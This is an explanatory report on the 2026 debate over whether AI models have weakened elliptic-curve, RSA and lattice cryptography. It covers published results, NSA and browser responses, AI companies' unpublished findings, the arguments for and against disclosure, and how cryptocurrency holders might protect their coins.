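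Qureshi did not change his mind about the risk itself until December. EconoTimes' *Dragonfly Managing Partner Says ECC Migration Timeline Could Be Months, Not Years* reported on the 4th that he now thought the evidence leaned towards elliptic curves having been weakened, though perhaps not fatally. He changed his mind because of Drake's confidence and the odds on Polymarket, a betting site. Neither is a mathematical result, and Polymarket bettors could also read Drake's posts, so Qureshi may have counted the same opinion twice.

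### What a 5% risk would justify

Suppose an exchange holds $10 billion of its customers' coins and would lose all of them if someone broke the cryptography. Suppose too that careful preparation would cost $50 million and save four fifths of the coins. These figures are illustrative.

| Chance of a break | Expected loss without preparation | Expected loss that preparation avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million | $400 million |
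| 1% | $100 million | $80 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $8 million |

If the chance of a break is 5%, the programme avoids expected losses of eight times its cost. It breaks even at a little over 0.6%, so it is still worth having at 1%. The exchange's managers could therefore believe that a break almost certainly won't happen and still be right to prepare for one.

The arithmetic doesn't show that 5% is the right starting figure, and Qureshi didn't claim it was. With a large enough loss in the second column, the same method would justify spending money on almost any imaginable disaster. Lindell's demand for evidence is strongest here. The exchange should prepare if the figure is 5% but not if it is 0.1%, and its managers couldn't determine from anything published in October which was closer to the truth.

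### An ability only weeks old

Lindell posted his reply two days after OpenAI's release, when outside cryptographers had no access to the model behind the release. Those who shared Drake's worry could fairly say that it was too early for the lack of a published attack to mean much.

In his version of this argument, Qureshi estimates that the world has a few thousand properly qualified codebreakers and expects AI to multiply that number by several orders of magnitude. Cryptographers used to call a system probably sound after a few years of failed attacks and almost certainly sound after ten. Qureshi thinks AI could soon do ten years of that work in months, or even overnight, so, like Green, he finds past failed attacks less reassuring than they used to be.

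Scott Aaronson's account suggests the same. He wrote that, according to his sources, AI companies had cautiously and quietly begun to study whether their newest internal models could break the most important cryptographic systems. If that work had only just begun in October, it was too early to expect results.

Some more invented numbers show the effect of time. Take Qureshi's 5% as the chance that an attack exists which AI can find. If such an attack had a 10% chance of becoming public by 8 October, hearing of none lowers the 5% only to about 4.5%. If the chance of its becoming public by early December were 50%, continued silence would lower the figure to about 2.6%. The argument from newness therefore gets weaker with each month of silence, unless laboratories are keeping their findings secret.

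Drake suspected that they were, and he may be right. But a published attack on ECDSA would have settled the question in his favour, so the lack of one is at least slight evidence against a break.

Claude's ability to find such attacks was also a little older than the October headlines suggested. Its attacks on HAWK and a cut-down version of AES had been public since July, and when Lindell wrote, nobody had yet published a comparable attack on elliptic curves.

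### Where the two sides agree

Neither Drake nor Qureshi claimed to have an attack, and Lindell did not rule one out. All three wanted preparation without panic. Qureshi agreed with Buterin that people who rushed to move their coins would probably lose more through mistakes than the threat justified, though he thought telling everyone to stay calm was becoming less effective as a main message.

Lindell favoured a conservative long-term plan, such as combining several algorithms. In a hybrid signature scheme, for example, the owner signs each payment with both ECDSA and a newer method, and the network accepts the payment only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. If each had a 5% chance of failing and the two were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 400. The real figure would be higher, since an AI able to break one might well be good at breaking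 the other. People on either side can support this approach without agreeing about which system is weaker.

They still disagreed about how much time there was. Alex Pruden, founder of the cryptography company Project Eleven, backed Drake and described encryption as an arms race between attack and defence. A co-host of the Moonshots podcast used the same comparison to reassure listeners, arguing that AI can also help find stronger cryptography. His colleague Alexander Wissner-Gross replied, in effect, that a blockchain takes years to adopt new signatures, which gives attackers the advantage. Lindell's plan suits a threat that develops over years, as SHA-1's weakness did, but it would be too slow for Drake's worst case.

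Coinbase began to act more urgently but still agreed with Lindell about the evidence. In a blog post of 28 November, reported in 智通财经's *AI“攻破”加密货币安全？* (2026), the company said there was no credible evidence that advances in AI directly threatened its customers' coins. Three days later, Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, still dismissed the rumours of broken encryption as irresponsible. On 3 December, the morning after the US agencies' warning, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced an internal "Code Red" to speed up the company's post-quantum protections. His reason was that further discoveries might shorten the time available. Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*, reported that there was still no evidence that anyone had cracked the cryptography securing Bitcoin.

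## What has been shown publicly about elliptic curves, RSA and lattices

The October warnings were about what AI might find. By 6 December 2026, AI had publicly found weaknesses in two of the three main families of public-key cryptography, but none that breaks the keys in normal use. Google DeepMind's agents had found an easier way to attack obsolete RSA keys, and Anthropic's models had found a theoretical weakness in the lattices behind the new standards. Nobody had published an attack on elliptic curves, the subject of Justin Drake's warning. The December alarm was still mostly about elliptic curves, because of what the US government and two browser makers did that week.

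### Elliptic curves and the move away from P-256

OpenAI's October papers contained no attack on ECDSA. The news in December concerned P-256, a curve that much of the web uses but Bitcoin doesn't. P-256 and Bitcoin's curve are the same size, and specialists have long rated both at about 128 bits of security.

Websites use P-256 in their certificates. When a browser connects to a shop, the shop sends a certificate containing its name and public key. The certificate is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check that the key belongs to the shop. Anyone who could forge the authority's signature could impersonate any website.

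Avesta Hojjati of the security firm Netwrix said in AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) that certificate authorities issued hundreds of millions of certificates in November, and that a little more than half contained a P-256 key. More than 60 authorities use the curve themselves. When an authority signs its customers' certificates with P-256, Hojjati said, "one key can affect millions of sites".

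Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site that still depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Google's stated reason was "increased urgency" in the move to post-quantum cryptography. It mentioned "emerging attacks" when recommending a new way to agree on keys, but it didn't describe any weakness in the curve. The German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* ("The curve that nobody names", 2026) points out that Google never mentions the US National Security Agency (NSA). However, Google's link about which replacement certificates it prefers leads to the NSA's guidance.

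Mozilla, which makes Firefox, explained more but set no date. Its cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck, quoted in the same German post, wrote that nobody had told Mozilla what the AI companies had found. They were assuming "a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis" of at least one widely used public-key system. They thought this might already allow states with large resources to attack a few valuable targets.

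Mozilla's cryptographers had read the same official statements as everyone else and drawn a cautious conclusion, so Mozilla's decision is not independent evidence that P-256 is weak. Google's decision would be better evidence if its engineers knew more than they had published, but the company did not immediately answer reporters' questions.

*Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that under Google's rule, Chrome will check only the certificate authorities' keys. A website whose own key uses P-256 can keep it for now, as long as no authority above it uses the curve. About one in four unexpired certificates depends on a P-256 authority, but nearly all of those will expire before the deadline, and most site owners won't notice the change.

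If anyone could cheaply work out private keys on P-256, the shop's own key would be as exposed as the authority's, and exempting it would make little sense. If an attack instead cost, say, $50 million per key, no thief would use it on a florist's website, but a government might use it on an authority's key that covers millions of sites. Google's rule fits an expensive attack better than a cheap one, but it also fits a company that knows of no attack and has started with the most valuable keys. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, saw no sign that the browser makers "believe there's a practical break of P-256 today".

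### Reading the NSA's guidance

On 2 December, a day before the browser makers acted, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In guidance published the same day, it told operators to record which algorithms they use and check for any that are missing from its two approved lists. Its examples of unlisted algorithms included Bitcoin's curve and every other elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, along with pairing-based cryptography, which Ethereum's validator signatures use.

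The NSA did not say that any of these algorithms was broken or weakened. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that none of them had been approved for national security systems. So operators of those systems should not have been relying on them even before the warning.

The most detailed public reading of the guidance came from Filippo Valsorda, the cryptographer who took the other side of Matthew Green's bet about ML-KEM. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and the curve behind X25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He had bet that a quantum computer would break X25519, but if he is right about the guidance, it is at risk from ordinary computers.

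He began with the NSA's statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. He inferred that the discoveries were classical, because a new quantum algorithm would be no great threat without better quantum computers, and the agencies had announced no advance in those. He then looked at which algorithms the NSA had told operators to find. These included the common 256-bit curves but not RSA, and the NSA still accepted P-384. Most pairing-based systems also use curves of about 256 bits.

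Accepting P-384 would make sense if the weakness still left larger curves harder to attack. The best published attack needs roughly 10³⁸ steps on P-256 and about 10⁵⁸ on P-384, so a method that made P-256 practical to attack could still leave P-384 out of reach for a while. Valsorda called P-384 and RSA a stopgap, because "attacks only get better".

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, trusted Valsorda's judgement but read the same list "with less confidence". Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the list to include them whether or not there was a new attack. AsiaOne reported that the NSA dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, which supports his point. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so an algorithm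 can be missing from its lists without being insecure. Garrett is a security developer and stresses that he is not a cryptographer, but his point is about how the NSA writes its lists.

The older lists explain most of what Valsorda noticed, but one footnote fits his reading better. On the usual scale, 3,072-bit RSA and P-256 both offer 128 bits of security, while 2,048-bit RSA offers 112. Yet the NSA accepts in the footnote that some older systems may need 2,048-bit RSA, while asking operators to look for P-256. The NSA may have a new reason to distrust small curves, or some old equipment may support only 2,048-bit RSA.

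Valsorda also saw signs of haste. The NSA had previously opposed hybrid methods for agreeing on keys, but it now allowed one that combines X25519 with ML-KEM, because browsers and servers already support it widely. The NSA could allow this even if X25519 is one of the suspect curves, because ML-KEM would still protect the connection if X25519 failed. The choice therefore suggests confidence in ML-KEM but is little evidence about X25519.

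On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about their unpublished findings (Anthropic, 2026) but did not name any affected system. Valsorda's conclusion about 256-bit curves is therefore a reasonable inference from the wording and timing of official documents, but nobody outside the companies and the government could check it against an actual result.

Officials had also said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggested that this might describe an attack so expensive that only a few organisations could run it. The phrase would also be accurate if no attack were practical yet.

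### RSA

Deccan Chronicle's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026) described weeks of speculation among researchers, before the NSA's warning, that AI might already have broken the encryption protecting everyday communications. Most of the rumours were about RSA.

The NSA's guidance makes it hard to believe that the agency knows of an adversary who can break large RSA keys. The guidance allows operators who cannot yet move to the new standards to use 3,072-bit RSA in the meantime. The agency might have reasons to keep quiet about a weakness in foreign systems, but this advice was for its own government's most sensitive networks.

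In September a team of researchers forged signatures for 1,024-bit RSA, whose keys are numbers about 309 digits long, half the length of those in common use. Schneier (2026) explained in *New Attack Against RSA* that the research behind the attack dated from 2007 and only the implementation was new. The team did not recover a private key, and its method works only on signatures without the formatting that RSA software normally adds.

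The computation took 1,380 core-years over five months, equivalent to about 3,300 processor cores running continuously. At an illustrative cloud price of two cents per core-hour, it would cost roughly $240,000. A criminal group could afford that, but it would have to find a valuable target still using such an old key in such an unusual way. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported that the work also lowered the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses, although the technique is practical only against 1,024-bit keys.

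Six weeks later, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost of forging 1,024-bit RSA signatures and found a cheaper way to factor the keys, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

On the usual scale, a 1,024-bit key offers about 80 bits of security and a 2,048-bit key about 112, so the larger key is around four billion times harder to break. Even a thousandfold reduction in the computation the attack needs would not make 2,048-bit keys practical to break.

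The DeepMind result still changes the October argument a little, because Govind Pimpale and Roberts had based their argument on AI's success in other kinds of mathematics. Since November, AI has made public progress on factoring, but so far this has only reduced the work needed to attack keys that people should already have replaced.

### Lattices

Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November, based on results from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent paper is about structured lattices, whose points follow extra algebraic patterns that keep keys small and calculations fast. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices. Unstructured lattices lack those patterns, so they are less efficient but may give an attacker less to exploit.

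The paper contains a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is much slower than existing attacks. Similarly, a removal firm that charges $1 million plus $1 a box is cheaper than one that charges $10 a box only for customers with more than about 111,000 boxes.

*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces most of Anthropic's announcement. The company said it had tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat to widely used systems. It still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. But its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, and it took the result as "a limited signal" that someone might find weaknesses in them later. The other three papers raised its confidence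 in unstructured lattices.

Anthropic shared the work with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, on 16 November, before publishing it, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). On the day of publication, CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which says that the best earlier attacks on the standards were already far beyond practical reach and that the new one needs "vastly more computation".

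They called the scale of the attack "galactic". It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

The result matters mainly if designers make the keys much larger. Security against quantum computers would then grow more slowly than specialists had believed, at least if designers enlarged each structured component. The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead use more components of the same size, so the speed-up doesn't apply directly to how people strengthen these systems in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

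The panel's members expect someone to improve the attack soon, but they don't know whether the improvements will make real keys any easier to break.

They also mentioned, in a footnote, separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving certain logic puzzles takes exponentially longer as the puzzles grow. The attacks are closer to the scenario feared in October than Anthropic's algorithm is, because they follow from AI disproving an assumption about what is hard and they don't need a quantum computer. But the panel described them as only slightly faster than exponential time, and it recommended continuing the move to the lattice standards.

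The panel agreed with Anthropic about unstructured lattices. The company had found no better attack on them, quantum or classical, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. The panel called this "meaningful evidence" for their security. An AI developer had made a serious attempt to break them, and outsiders could read about what failed as well as what worked.

Valsorda was encouraged that AI companies were evidently examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that the published results were "the best they found". The papers alone cannot establish that these were the best results, because a company could have withheld a stronger one. The joint statement of 5 December supports his view, since Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their private findings left those standards unaffected.

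#### Vitalik Buterin's prediction so far

In October Buterin expected lattices to "take serious hits" over two years. Eight weeks later, structured lattices had taken two theoretical hits, but neither made attacks on the standards practical, and the evidence on unstructured lattices had shifted in favor of their security. So far he has been right that AI would reduce confidence in the lattices most people are adopting, but the damage has been less than "serious".

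The panel's advice partly supported the worry that organisations might have to move twice. Its members recommended choosing the highest security level each application can handle and combining systems that rest on different mathematics. They also wanted software designed so that its owners can replace an algorithm quickly, and they asked standards bodies to approve more varied alternatives, even less efficient ones. But they opposed waiting for those alternatives, because delay would leave people dependent on RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack requires.

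Green's bet against ML-KEM was still open in December because nobody had published a break of ML-KEM or X25519. But official advice favoured ML-KEM, and doubts about X25519 had grown.

### The June deadlines and the December advice

In June 2026, before any of this, President Trump signed an executive order giving federal agencies until 2035 to complete the move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin reported that the most valuable and sensitive systems must use it sooner, by 2030 for key agreement and by 2031 for digital signatures.

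National security systems have a closer deadline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the December warning came a month before requirements due on 1 January 2027. The NSA would have had cause to remind operators that week anyway, which is another reason to be careful about inferring an attack from the timing. But a routine deadline doesn't explain why the agency mentioned discoveries by AI companies.

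The order gave agencies an extra year for signatures, which makes sense if the danger is a future quantum computer. Such a machine could decrypt traffic recorded years earlier, but nobody can use it to forge a signature before it exists. A classical attack would make the extra year unsafe, because forgery could begin as soon as somebody had the method. Valsorda wrote that post-quantum signatures had gone "from a later thing to a now thing". Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, three years before the first of the June deadlines.

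Signatures are also the harder part for the web. Moving certificates from P-256 to P-384 or RSA protects them only against an attack on small curves, since a quantum computer would break all three. Google says a complete move will need a new kind of certificate, which it expects certificate authorities to offer very early in 2027.

Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still told businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Valsorda went further than these experts about elliptic curves, but he agreed with officials that the public had no reason to panic.

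The table compares the October claims with the results that outsiders could examine by 6 December.

| System | October claim | What has been shown | Practical break or theoretical weakening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Drake: wallet signatures might break within months, in the worst case | No published attack; Google and Mozilla are leaving P-256 without citing one | Neither in public |
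| RSA | Green: all public-key cryptography might be lost | Cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys; 2,048-bit and larger keys remain secure | Practical forgery only for obsolete keys in unusual use |
| Structured lattices, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Buterin: lattices would take "serious hits" within two years | A quantum attack slower than known methods at real key sizes, and slight classical gains in theory | Theoretical weakening |
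| Unstructured lattices | The same prediction | No better attack in Anthropic's papers, and stronger theoretical support | Neither |

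## Whether AI companies hold results they have not published

Outsiders can check the October warnings only against published results. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained no attack on a cryptographic system. Justin Drake found this suspicious and thought somebody might be withholding results, while Lucien Bourdon, the analyst at Trezor, took it as a sign that no such results existed. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had unpublished findings about cryptography in use, but they did not say which systems the findings affect or exactly when they made them.

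### What the silence in October could show

Drake's inference works only if a company that had found a serious weakness would keep it quiet, and a company that had found nothing would be fairly likely to say so. Bourdon's works only if a company has looked for weaknesses and would publish any it found.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider initially sees a 5% chance that a company has found a serious weakness. The company then publishes hundreds of papers, none of them about breaking cryptography. How much the outsider should revise the 5% estimate depends on the company's publishing habits.

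| If the company finds a weakness | If it finds nothing | Chance that it has found one, given its silence |
|---|---|---|
| It always keeps quiet | It says so half the time | About 10% |
| It publishes four times in five | It always keeps quiet | About 1% |
| It always keeps quiet | It always keeps quiet | 5% |

The first row is Drake's case and the second is Bourdon's, but the third is closest to what outsiders knew about OpenAI. The company had published papers on only about one in eleven of the problems it gave its model. A failed attempt at factoring would have been one more unpublished problem among some 3,600, and OpenAI may never have included cryptography. So Drake had little reason to expect OpenAI to announce such a failure.

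Bourdon had little reason to expect an AI company to announce a success. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that in July Anthropic shared its attacks on HAWK and a cut-down version of AES with the US government and industry partners before publishing them. Anthropic could publish the attacks because neither threatened a system in use. A company that took the same care over a weakness in a widely used system might not publish it for years.

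Drake had better support from Scott Aaronson, who reported in October that AI companies had quietly begun testing their newest models on important cryptographic systems. If his sources were right, the companies were at least looking for weaknesses.

### Aaronson's "bombshells"

On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were "sitting on one or more bombshells", and he predicted that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". Mowshowitz, who quotes both remarks, thinks that much of the talk that followed was based on a misreading. Aaronson had predicted a future break, but according to the rumours AI companies were already "cracking" encryption. The mistake was easy to make because "sitting on" a bombshell suggests a finished result.

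This was one academic's opinion, though Aaronson is well connected. By 28 November speculation was widespread. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano blockchain, said he had received a briefing on a forthcoming Anthropic paper and posted a hash of its title. A hash normally hides its input, but people can guess a title because it is made of familiar words, and Hoskinson hadn't added random characters to prevent this. Somebody had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning.

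Anthropic published its lattice papers that evening, and for about a day they seemed to explain the rumours. On 1 December, Recht called the talk of cracked encryption irresponsible. He was right that nobody had shown a broken system, but on 2 December the US government confirmed that companies had told it about weaknesses in cryptography that was in use.

### OpenAI's instruction to its researchers

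The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. The article, *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, appeared on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's papers.

This was a press report about an internal instruction. Chen might have been reacting to a discovery, complying with a government request, or trying to prevent anyone from finding an attack by accident before the company had decided how to handle one. The instruction would be hard to follow fully, because a researcher can't always tell in advance which problems are dangerous. The attack on SIKE, for example, used a theorem that was not written for cryptography.

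Bourdon's inference depends on someone looking for attacks. If OpenAI's staff did stop looking, the lack of new attacks from the company after that date is very weak evidence of how strong the systems are.

### The official statements of 2 December

The first official confirmation came on Wednesday 2 December in a joint statement from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. They said American companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they assessed that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the cryptography.

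In a separate release that day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). A threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, but the two documents would leave readers with rather different impressions. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" and that this one had surprised him.

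Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own statement. They said they "strongly support" the government's guidance and were helping other organisations to follow it, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). They added nothing about the discoveries. A company's signature does not confirm a weakness, since the company could have signed simply because it trusted the NSA or had wanted the upgrade for years.

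At least one signatory outside the AI laboratories knew more than had been published. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that he said he couldn't give all the details yet.

### Confirmation from the companies

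On 3 December the Financial Times reported that private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic lay behind the government's warning. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper on the record that somebody had made a "new" and "valid" discovery. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA had briefed Whitehouse's agency, and that Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat. His statement adds some support because it comes from an official of a second government, but he did not explain how his agency had checked the discovery.

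Martin Shkreli falsely claimed in a post on 4 December, between this report and the companies' confirmation, that OpenAI had proved P = BQP. Mowshowitz treats the post as trolling, and Chen flatly denied the claim. People might have dismissed it two days earlier, but by then the government had said that companies were holding secret results, and outsiders could not check a denial.

The joint statement of 5 December confirmed the main points of the Financial Times report. Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the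 findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

Drake was therefore right that companies might hold cryptographic results they had not published. The statement doesn't show that he was right about the October release, because OpenAI may have found its weakness after the 6th. Bourdon was talking about ECDSA, and neither company has named an affected system, so nobody outside them can tell whether he was wrong. Aaronson's claim about what laboratories already had seems correct, provided that "bombshell" can mean a weakness with no immediate danger to the public. His prediction of a break in a deployed system is still unconfirmed.

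### The reported pauses in research

On 6 December two news organisations, citing unnamed sources, described much longer dealings between the companies and the government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that private talks had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

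VandeHei wrote that the administration then asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that all three had paused at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's almost at a standstill since November. If the October date is correct, the NSA was already worried around the time that Drake and Yehuda Lindell were arguing on X, but that doesn't show what any company had found by then.

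The reports are slightly at odds with the joint statement, in which the companies wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. Both could be true if the companies still run limited tests but have stopped trying to develop attacks.

The NSA was also considering permanent rules, according to the Reuters story carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). As Faisal describes the proposals, people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry would need government security clearances, the NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users would be less able to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency had shared the proposals with companies, but none had become a rule by 6 December.

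### The case for withholding details

Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser normally tells its maker in private and often publishes about 90 days later, by which time the maker has sent most users a fix. When the flaw is in the mathematics of a cryptographic system, everyone who uses that system has to switch to a different one. Switching might take months for a browser, but it could take years for a payment terminal or a satellite. If a company published a method of attack now, attackers could start work long before most owners had finished switching.

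The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, which is another reason for delay. Many secrets lose their value with age. A company's plan to buy a rival, for example, is worth stealing this month but may be public by next summer, so even a year's delay would protect it.

These arguments apply most clearly to the method, and it is less obvious why the companies shouldn't at least name the affected systems. The best reason is that a hint can be enough to start others working on a problem, as when OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour. If the companies said that a particular cryptographic system had a mathematical weakness, anybody with a capable model and a few million dollars would know which system to attack.

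VandeHei also reports that some in the intelligence agencies worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. Restricting access to the findings reduces that risk, and pausing the research limits how much could be stolen.

All of this gains some time, but probably not much. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do the same. The companies themselves wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Drake gives the laboratories a nine-month lead, but the discoveries date from "recent months", so part of that lead had passed before the public heard of them. Withholding the details until mid-2027, when the two companies expect to have moved their own systems, is therefore easier to defend than withholding them until everybody has moved. Federal agencies alone have until 2035, and the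 details are unlikely to stay secret that long.

### The case against

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) makes the fullest argument for openness. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, worries that people who don't know what is wrong will rush to replace everything. A hospital that can afford to replace ten of its forty systems this year needs to know which ten to choose. If it tries to replace all forty at once, it may take down its own patient records. Soghoian thinks such hurried upgrades could do serious damage across the economy.

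In a short statement on 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptographic standards, told organisations to speed up and to begin with high-risk and critical systems, but it named no algorithms. Soghoian points out that the statement addressed the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the published lattice papers, and didn't seem to mention the private findings. NIST did not link to the statement from its home page.

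The vagueness also misled some readers. The agencies' warning came two days after Anthropic's lattice papers, and Matishak and Martin noted that it was unclear whether the two were connected. ABC News devoted much of its report on the warning to those papers. Readers who concluded that the new weakness was in lattices would have had a reason to avoid ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice-based standards the government wanted them to adopt. The companies corrected this three days later with a single sentence that revealed nothing about their methods, and that they or the government could have included on 2 December.

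Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire guesses, including fears that banks were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Nobody had said whether the findings only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke a system completely. Reporters also had to guess how strongly to word their articles. Geller began his by writing that, according to the government, AI models were "getting closer to cracking the encryption that underpins all of modern life", a stronger claim than any in the agencies' joint statement.

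Mowshowitz records that Vitalik Buterin criticised the communications on the evening of 2 December. Four days later, Buterin's own warning about Ethereum validators' signatures had a similar fault, because he relied on word from informal networks. He did name the curve, so developers knew what to replace. But neither he nor the agencies gave outsiders an attack to examine, so people had to decide how far to trust them.

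Statements from the NSA are harder to trust because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian calls it a generally mistrusted agency but concedes it was the most useful source of technical information that week. He wants to know whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses and kept them for spying. Whitehouse described the discovery as "new", which suggests it had not, but he could speak only for what he knew and was free to say. A rule giving the NSA the first look at companies' findings would worsen the conflict between these two roles, because the agency could learn of a weakness while everyone else was still relying on the system.

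Secrecy also undermines one of the companies' own arguments. They defended their testing by arguing that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. In July Matthew Green had expressed a similar hope, imagining in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that "the cryptanalysis literature gets a lot more robust". Findings that the companies don't publish add nothing to that literature. The public also has to take the companies' word that the new standards are unaffected, although the published lattice papers give that claim some independent support.

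Soghoian and the companies agree that stopping the research would be a mistake. He thinks telling laboratories to stop is unwise and won't work, and the companies cite Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. A pause would reduce what a thief could steal from an American laboratory, but it would also stop that laboratory from finding any weaknesses in the replacements that governments are now telling everyone to depend on.

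Soghoian proposes that the government brief academic cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST representing the government instead of the NSA. As he understands it, the experts who know about the findings have had to promise secrecy, and would risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they broke that promise. His plan would let independent experts assess the findings for the public without releasing the method. It would be hard to decide how much they could say. A public warning that the threat is serious and that certain systems should be replaced first would help a hospital, but it would also show attackers which systems to study.

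## Whether moving coins or changing blockchains would protect holders

Cryptocurrency holders have had to decide what to do without knowing which systems the companies' secret findings affect. In October, Justin Drake suggested bunker mode, which requires no new technology or anyone's permission but protects coins only while they stay where they are. Haseeb Qureshi and some Bitcoin developers would rather change the blockchains themselves, which could protect far more people, but only after a great many of them agreed to the change.

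### How bunker mode works

Suppose a woman holds ten bitcoins at an address she has already paid from, so her public key is visible on the blockchain. To enter bunker mode, she has her wallet generate a new key pair and hash the new public key to make an address, then sends the coins there. Anybody can see the new address and the amount, but not the new public key. An attacker who could turn public keys into private ones would first have to reverse the hash, which nobody knows how to do.

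Suppose a holder has ten bitcoins at an address whose public key has never been published, and she wants to pay someone one bitcoin. Other computers need the public key to check her signature, so her wallet publishes it with the payment, and any coins left at that address are then exposed. She therefore has to send the other nine bitcoins to another unused address, which a Bitcoin wallet can do within the same payment. If she received the coins at the old address in several deposits, she has to move all of them, because one key controls them all.

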